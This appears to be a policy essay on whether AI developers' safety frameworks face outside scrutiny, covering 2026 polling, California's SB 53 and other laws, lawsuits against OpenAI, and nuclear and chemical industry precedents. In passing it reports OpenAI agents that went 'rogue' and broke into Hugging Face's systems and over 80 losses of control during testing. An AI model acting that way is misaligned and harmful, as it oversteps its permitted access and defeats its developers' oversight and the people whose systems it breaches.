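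The concern people express when pollsters ask about AI seems to have been high already and to have stayed high. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 62% said AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face, a literal example of AI getting out of control, happened between the two polls.

The share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction in answer to the open question rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with "rogue" models may have caused the latest rise. Together with the flat Reuters/Ipsos figure, this would mean that people thought of the danger more readily, though few changed their minds about whether AI was dangerous.

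Two random samples of 300 would rarely differ by ten points by chance. But the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they may follow AI news more closely than other Americans. The Observatory also found that some participants did not take every question seriously. It considers the 34% not very meaningful by itself and puts more weight on the trend. That seems right if the kind of people who use Prolific has not changed much since 2022.

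Other pollsters also found that AI was becoming a greater concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-leaning polling firm, ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that it had already overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Gizmodo gives neither the dates nor the sample size, which makes the ranking hard to compare with the other polls.

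Gallup's list of midterm issues suggests that AI entered electoral politics through the construction of data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI companies train and run their models. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters on 1–19 October and asked how important each of 11 topics, including data centre construction, was to their vote. The economy, health care and the war with Iran came top, as Saad reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 30% rated data centre construction extremely important. Climate change came last with 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Neither outlet mentions a separate item on AI itself.

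In an NBC News exit poll in November, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes them as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The 23% is so close to the AP Voter Poll's quarter for AI that the news organisations may have been describing the same question in different words. If so, the two results are not separate evidence that voters cared about both issues, and the figure for AI may really be a figure for data centres.

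### What people worry about instead

Catastrophic risk from AI competes for attention with everything else in people's lives. In a survey of 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, while 74% were very concerned about the price of gasoline and energy and 73% about the price of food and consumer goods. The figure for gasoline and energy had been 43% in January, before the war with Iran. A war can therefore raise a competing concern by some 30 points within months, and AI companies can benefit from the distraction without doing anything. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), Pew's report on the midterms, found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

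When people think about AI, they often think about jobs. Nearly four in five of Blue Rose's respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and nearly 60% preferred help for those workers to incentives for AI companies. The wording was not entirely neutral, since it said the incentives might let companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". But AP-NORC found much the same priority with a plainer question. About as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

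Others worry about deception. A post-election poll of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, by Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research, found that more than seven in ten were concerned about misleading political content made with AI. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than half believed they had come across political content during the campaign that used AI.

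Data centres drew the strongest political reaction. Three in four voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new one in their community. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures to limit construction. The survey researchers who wrote the article had asked 1,000 adults about data centres in August and let opponents explain why in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

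That respondent was asking for roughly what a safety framework is supposed to provide, but in answer to a question about a building. A data centre is an easier target than a framework because residents can see it, hear it and connect it with their electricity bills. It also needs approval from someone who may be up for election. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University, quoted by EconoTimes, said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Capability thresholds have no physical presence, and voters have no say in where companies set them.

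Most of these worries would not lead anyone to a safety framework, because the frameworks deal with other things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, has thresholds for cyberattacks but none for lost jobs, noise or electricity prices. A voter worried about fake campaign videos would not find much there either.

It is harder to explain why people who want AI kept under human control paid little attention to the frameworks, which do address their concern. AP-NORC asked them what the government should do, but few had much faith in politicians. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed about the poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but said his main concern was losing his job. Asked about where AI was heading, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do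 to control it". One interview can't establish how the country feels, but a person who feels this way has no obvious reason to look up a company's safety policy, even if he has heard that it exists.

It is unknown how many people have heard of the companies' safety frameworks. None of these polls, as reported, asked about them. The closest is a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, in which EconoTimes reports that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 91% considered guardrails for AI important. People could give both answers without knowing that the companies had already written their own standards, or might support independent standards because they did know, so the poll cannot show how familiar people were with the frameworks. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by asking people whether they had heard of OpenAI's Preparedness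 Framework, and also asking about an invented document to see how many people claim to have heard of things they haven't.

Support for AI rules was much lower when they had to compete with other priorities. Before the election, around 4 in 10 registered voters told AP-NORC that new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress, while about 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs*. Even those 4 in 10 may have wanted laws about jobs, children or data centres rather than safety frameworks.

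### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has a general theory of why business so often gets its way on subjects like this. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied corporate control rules in several European countries and Japan, particularly those that make it easier or harder to take over a company against its managers' wishes. These rules matter a great deal to managers, but most voters never think about them. Culpepper argued that managers generally got the rules they wanted, largely regardless of which parties were in power.

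In Culpepper's account, a politician has little to gain from mastering a technical subject that voters ignore. Managers follow it closely because their positions depend on it, and they usually know more about it than officials do. Legislators therefore defer to managers, often through informal working groups in which business representatives help write the rules. Journalists tend to defer to managers too. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. If the rules are informal, businesses may write their own, which he calls private interest governance.

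Business loses much of this advantage when voters start to care. Politicians can then win support by taking on companies, and a reputation for expertise is no longer enough to settle the argument. Executive pay is one of Culpepper's examples of a subject that became noisy in this way. Under his theory, business can still win a noisy dispute, but it has to fight for what it used to get with little opposition.

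Much of this theory fits the frameworks well. They are technical, and the companies that wrote them know more about the models than anyone else does. Reporters may add little to what a company announces, as the coverage of Astra showed. The theory also explains how 86% of adults can support independent standards with little result. Politicians respond to what might lose them votes, and a preference that people express only when a pollster asks is unlikely to do that.

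The theory fits less well in other ways. AI developers put out press releases about the rules they had written, which managers who benefit from quiet do not normally do, and Karnofsky was even counting on the fear of embarrassment. By October 2026, as AP noted, leaders of the companies developing the most capable models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, an odd request from an industry that was getting what it wanted without public attention.

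A defender of the theory could reply that companies wanted attention for having a framework but were less keen on attention to its details. The silent revisions Zhu counted are consistent with this, though they don't prove intent. But the reply doesn't explain why a company would ask for binding regulation, unless the company expects to have a large part in writing it.

Culpepper's theory also works best when businesses want the same thing. AI developers compete with each other, and a strict framework is more expensive for a company whose rivals have loose ones, so a careful developer might welcome scrutiny of the others. It is also hard to say what it means for business to "prevail" over a voluntary document. With a takeover law, one can compare what managers asked for with what the legislature passed. There is no similar comparison for xAI's loose framework, because the company might otherwise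 have written a strict one or none at all.

The biggest difficulty is that the politics of AI were noisy by late 2026. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on election campaigns, also struggled to turn pro-AI money into victories, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Culpepper would predict roughly this result for business in a noisy contest, but the evidence is weak because prices were the dominant issue and many industry-backed candidates might have lost anyway.

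The theory can accommodate this if one applies it to each issue separately instead of to AI as a whole. Data centres became noisy while the frameworks stayed quiet. But Culpepper's account explains what happens once a subject is quiet or noisy better than it explains which part of a subject voters will focus on. In this case, they focused on data centres, which they could see. A senator can respond to them by opposing a tax break for data centres, which doesn't require knowing what a capability threshold is.

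When voters care about a subject, promises about it can come under scrutiny, as happened in Texas. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, kept telling voters that his pause existed "in name only", and she won. Public Citizen could compare the governor's promise with the permits, but outsiders have no such records for OpenAI's promises about internal use.

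## Why lawmakers and regulators rarely tested companies against their frameworks

Before 2026, no American law assigned anyone to compare an AI developer's conduct with its safety framework, although officials can demand records that outsiders never see. Developers did not have to publish a framework, and those that did could withhold the evidence behind their decisions and delete commitments that had become inconvenient. Critics who thought a developer had broken a promise had no official body to rule on the complaint.

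A state attorney general can sue a company that misleads the public about safety, so even voluntary promises carry some legal risk. But the attorney general has to show that the company's statements were misleading, which is difficult when the wording is as loose as xAI's. A developer that has published no framework is even less exposed, so this kind of law puts companies at greater risk the more they promise.

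Few legislators were trying to change this. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. About 320 dealt with deepfakes and 33 were broad consumer protection bills. Only a dozen, in nine states, dealt with the kind of AI safety that the frameworks cover.

### How SB 53 gave a framework legal force

One of the dozen bills, California's SB 53, became the first American law on safety frameworks. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his broader bill to regulate the largest models, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

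The main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), each company must publish a framework that describes how it assesses risk thresholds, applies mitigations and takes account of national and international standards, and must review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments. Zhu notes that a company that makes a material change to its framework has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification.

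Under SB 53, a company that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state can now take a company to court for leaving out a safeguard it promised, but the law does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer over a breach, though an employee can sue over retaliation for reporting one. Much of the evidence goes to a different body, the Office of Emergency Services. Developers must tell it about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send it a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

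Those summaries could help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but outsiders will not see them. SB 53 exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year, and the attorney general must report on what employees have disclosed. The law firm ZwillGen points out that both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so readers are unlikely to learn which company had a problem.

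### What lawmakers removed from the bill

SB 53 might have given officials much more to work with. Lawmakers narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, as analyses for the California Legislature and its California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee record:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | No requirement |
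| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader definition | Some categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Excludes contractors |
| False or misleading statements | Violation | No violation if reasonable and in good faith |

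Of the amendments to SB 53, the removal of the audits matters most for testing companies against their frameworks. Auditors could have told the attorney general whether a company had applied a safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without them, enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's own suspicions. The other amendments make some of those sources less useful, because journalists cannot obtain the confidential summaries and contractors have less protection if they report problems. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

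The new definition of an incident mattered within a year. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. No one has reported that OpenAI's agents physically hurt anybody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, and one could try to argue that the agents did this. But according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack. Wiener considers that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had asked the state to strengthen it, which it did before Pho's article appeared.

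### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, so no one could use the law to test a company in 2026. Once it takes effect, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

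Illinois went further than California in requiring outside checks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315, which passed in 2026, as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California removed a similar requirement from its own bill. But Gallagher warns that a company can easily pass an audit if the framework it wrote for itself is easy to follow.

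The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with it. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can therefore see more of the evidence under the European rules than under California's SB 53, but the public may see less. The blog post *The Safe Harbor Trap* criticises the Code for treating public disclosure as optional when California requires it.

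The maximum fines also differ greatly. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, the company earns $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, in about 11 minutes. The European maximum for a company with that turnover would be about $1.4 billion. A Californian court might find many violations in one case, and the bad publicity might hurt more than the fine. Still, a company deciding whether to delay an important release would have little reason to worry about the penalty itself.

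### A second framework for the lawyers

Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for setting undemanding standards in it, as long as the framework covers the required subjects. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but shortly before it took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Gallagher considers the new document significantly thinner than the RSP because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments are therefore in a voluntary document, while the one with legal force leaves much more to the company's discretion.

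In February 2026, Anthropic dropped what remained of its commitment to pause. California's SB 53 gave the attorney general little basis to object, because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary document and not in its separate document for that law. Gallagher expects other developers to follow Anthropic's example, reasoning that they are unlikely to accept more legal risk than the company with the strongest reputation for safety. OpenAI also has a separate document for SB 53.

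Anthropic could reply that keeping the legal document separate protects the RSP. If every sentence in the RSP could lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would probably insist on removing the ambitious ones, and employees would lose a standard they could hold the company to. This is a reasonable argument for having two documents, but it does not explain why the legal one has to be so thin. Members of the public who read the RSP could also easily assume that California can enforce it.

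The rule about revisions does not solve this either. Anthropic promises in its Frontier Compliance Framework to provide a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, in almost the same words as SB 53. But the law does not define a "material modification", so in practice the company decides first which revisions it has to explain. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list every change to a commitment.

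### The case for a flexible law

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, defends laws that leave the details to companies. In Gallagher's summary of his argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. He thinks SB 53's non-prescriptive approach is arguably a strength. If a legislature required a specific list of tests, the best models might pass all of them within a year, leaving the tests useless for assessing the danger.

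Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that the public may suffer serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that will help governments write better rules later. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. Judged by the evidence it produces, the law could be working well even if California never collected a fine.

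Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want companies to write them either. She describes an alternative proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private bodies it licensed would compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such system exists yet.

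Ball's argument is a good reason to let a company choose its own methods, but a much weaker reason not to check whether the company used them. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the test it had promised without knowing the best possible test for a cyberattack. California could have kept the audits in SB 53 without making the law less flexible.

Verification also depends on officials who can judge a company's evidence. Soon after the law passed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain. Such people are in demand. One contributor to the Carnegie study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

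### Why Congress did not act

By mid-2026, Congress had not given any federal agency the power to check the frameworks. Much of the debate in Washington was about whether to stop states from regulating AI.

In 2025, some members of Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta opposed the ban, which failed in July, according to his office. Later that year, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or for independent checks on them.

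Companies understandably want to follow one national rule instead of fifty. But people who wanted stricter regulation had reason to fear that a federal law would abolish the only rules that existed and put little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed making even SB 53 the national standard, and quoted Newsom's own view that it "does a little, not enough". A federal bill would therefore have had to be strong enough for these critics to give up the state laws and weak enough for the White House to accept. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests letting the states experiment first. It observes that the most demanding state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law, and that Congress could learn from the results.

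The other main reason for inaction was competition with China. The Trump administration has treated AI as a race that the United States must win, so any rule that slows American companies looks like help for their rivals. Safety frameworks are an obvious target for this argument because their strictest commitments are to stop development. The companies used much the same reasoning when they wrote exceptions in case a competitor behaves recklessly.

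The risk of falling behind China is a stronger argument against a compulsory pause than against a duty to disclose. Publishing a framework and letting an inspector check it would take some of a company's time, but probably not enough to decide a race between countries. CSIS suggests that federal legislation could even increase trust in American technology abroad. Fear of China may have kept Congress from considering modest rules as well as drastic ones.

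Federal officials relied on cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers, who can choose which tests to agree to and can withdraw. In a letter about regulation, OpenAI cited its commitment to work with the centre, and *The Safe Harbor Trap* objected that the company was presenting voluntary engagement as equivalent to full compliance with regulation.

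### What California has enforced

Fortune noted in February 2026 that the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could become the first test of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. By mid-November, California does not appear to have announced a penalty against any company for breaking its own safety framework. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that month that the state was still at the beginning of implementation. They list unsettled questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

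After the break-in at Hugging Face, the attorney general sought evidence himself instead of waiting to get it through SB 53. In September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents involving its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed when Bonta sued on 16 November, alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

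According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which no one could have learned from reading a framework. But even with a subpoena, Bonta says he does not know the full extent of the company's violations. OpenAI disputes his account of its conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

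Bonta's lawsuit comes close to testing OpenAI against its own rules. He alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The front page of the complaint names California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law can also cover conduct that other statutes forbid, so the case may still involve SB 53.

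Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that under the older laws Bonta chose, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, a tiny fraction of the maximum under SB 53. But Bonta does not have to show that the hack meets SB 53's definition of an incident, and he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to. Such an order could matter far more than a fine to a company of OpenAI's size.

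Bonta also sued despite the state's financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. That could make California officials hesitate to confront these companies, although there is no direct evidence that it delayed this case.

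Four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, also went to court on 12 November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 does not allow them to sue a company for breaking its framework, so Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies, like Bonta's lawsuit, on a law that California passed decades before any AI company published a safety framework.

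## How scrutiny arose for other corporate risks

Nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers, Nike and Facebook all wrote safety rules for themselves before AI developers did, and in each case someone eventually started to check whether the companies behaved as they claimed. The same questions apply to each case: what insiders and critics already knew, what brought the problem to wider attention, whether people also examined the companies' own rules, and how much of the change lasted.

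### How a disaster leads to new rules

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied why some accidents change the law and others don't. He built on John Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, a sudden harm that draws politicians' attention to an issue. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland counts an event as a potential focusing event if it is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The timing matters because a company usually learns of a problem before the public does and can prepare its defence. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards.

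In Birkland's account, a disaster changes policy only if groups that already want a change are ready to use it to argue that their proposal would have prevented the harm. They have to act quickly because attention fades, and their opponents try to delay the change until people start to think about the costs. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before and were more likely to mention particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general.

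Birkland once thought that focusing events also helped people understand what had gone wrong, but he takes this back in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper he describes as work in progress. The September 11 hijackers, for example, carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress later dealt with both problems, but its most immediate response was the Patriot Act, a set of criminal justice powers, most of which the political right had wanted for years. A proposal can succeed because it is ready, even if it is only loosely connected to the cause of the disaster.

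### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its fuel melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Well over 100,000 people left the area, but by all accounts the accident killed nobody.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing that this could damage the fuel if it happened at full power, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could also put off difficult problems by labelling them "generic". A new plant could then get its licence before anyone had solved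 them, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a chapter of its report.

President Jimmy Carter had appointed this 12-member commission two weeks after the accident. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, led it, and it reported in October 1979, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by NEI, the industry's trade association. The commission looked beyond the valve and concluded, in the chapter *Attitudes and Practices*, that the accident would have been a minor incident if people had not made mistakes. It found problems with the operators, the managers and the regulator, so within seven months of the accident, scrutiny had extended to how the companies ran their plants.

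The commission wanted strict government standards but did not think that meeting them would guarantee safety. In its *Commission Recommendations*, it told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the commission of avoiding clear answers and noted that the nuclear industry was relieved.

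The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. They fund and oversee it, and no law created it. INPO sends teams to every plant to look for weaknesses and gives each plant an unpublished score from one to four. On paper, this looks like self-regulation that a company can safely ignore.

The utilities could not ignore INPO, partly because the Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of every American reactor share the cost of a serious accident at any of them. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, a blog post very critical of the NRC, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities therefore gave INPO the authority to press individual members for changes, an arrangement that the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls unique. INPO also uses embarrassment. Each year, in a closed session,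 it shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

If all this failed, INPO could take its findings to the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had done so twice by the late 1990s, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

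The main study of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title describes how the utilities saw their position after the accident. Rees considers INPO a surprising success and describes the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". How much INPO contributed to the improvement is hard to tell, because the government tightened its own rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that the NRC hired 146 inspectors and Carter signed a law with harsher penalties and compulsory evacuation plans. But the government rules probably don't explain all of the improvement, since a consultant told E&E News for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does".

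The timing of the Three Mile Island accident also helped critics of the nuclear industry. Birkland cites research showing that the government had shifted from promoting nuclear power to regulating it about five years earlier. The industry argued that the accident was a success because the backup systems had worked, which was a defensible claim given that no one had died. The accident still had a large effect, partly because an independent regulator already existed and many people had already stopped believing the industry's assurances.

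INPO was still operating in 2026. Few people outside the utilities had heard of it, and it had had little contact with some of the companies designing new reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Checks on a company's safety practices can evidently last for decades without much public interest if the checkers have enough power over the company.

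### Bhopal and the pollution figures

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Inspectors from the American parent company had reported serious safety problems at the plant in 1982, and Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, had published warnings. Americans took more notice when a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital in August 1985.

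Campaigners in the United States had already spent some years asking for "right to know" laws that would make companies tell workers and neighbours about dangerous chemicals, and several states had passed them. Congress adopted the idea in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act set up the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database in which manufacturers have to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Nobody had tracked these releases nationally before 1987. Most of the releases are routine emissions, not accidents like the one in Bhopal, so here too Congress adopted a proposal that was ready but only loosely related to the disaster.

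The government published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether they told journalists and investors anything new. Companies with higher pollution figures were more likely to get press coverage. To find out what investors thought, he used an event study, which compares the return on a company's shares that day with the return one would have expected from their usual relationship to the market:

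$$AR_i = R_i - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_m)$$

Here $R_i$ is the return on company $i$'s shares, $R_m$ is the return on the market, and the two estimated coefficients describe how the shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return, $AR_i$, is the difference between the shares' actual return and the return the coefficients predict from the market's. Hamilton found statistically significant negative abnormal returns. The average company lost $4.1 million in market value on the first day.

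This is well-known evidence that publishing facts about a company's conduct can cost it money, but it has a weakness. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that every company in such a study has the same event date. If some other news moved the shares of many polluting companies that day, their abnormal returns would not be independent of each other. With $N$ companies, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average abnormal return is

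$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right].$$

A researcher who assumes independence sets $\rho$ to zero. For 400 companies, a correlation of only 0.02 would make the true standard error about three times that researcher's estimate, which could easily make a significant result insignificant. When Bui corrected for this correlation among oil companies, she found no significant effect on share prices around the publication dates. She studied only one industry, so she did not show that Hamilton's result was wrong for all industries, but his result is less secure than it first appears.

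Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) praised the programme as highly cost-effective. Bui doubts that disclosure caused the whole decline. There are no earlier figures to compare with, and companies estimated their own emissions, often with obvious errors. Oil refineries' toxic emissions fell along with their emissions of ordinary pollutants that the government already regulated. Refineries also released less in states with stricter rules on toxic chemicals. Bui concludes that the TRI probably worked mainly by giving state and local officials figures they could use to regulate.

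She also explains why consumers might not react. Someone who reads a food label can avoid the fat, but a buyer of petrol gets the same petrol whether or not the refinery pollutes. Similarly, reading a developer's safety framework won't make its chatbot more useful to the reader, so most customers have little reason to read it.

Journalists have more reason to look, at least where there are enough of them. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. Repeated disclosure may also help. Bui describes a study of chemical companies by Khanna and colleagues, who found that investors reacted to repeated disclosures because they could compare a company's performance from year to year. The study had the same statistical flaw as Hamilton's, but a single pollution figure does mean little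 without another to compare it with.

### Testing the chemical industry's code

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989, a few months after the first pollution figures came out. Every member had to adopt it. The industry had a bad reputation by then. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

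Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but King and Lenox note that it set no target for results. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and it could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

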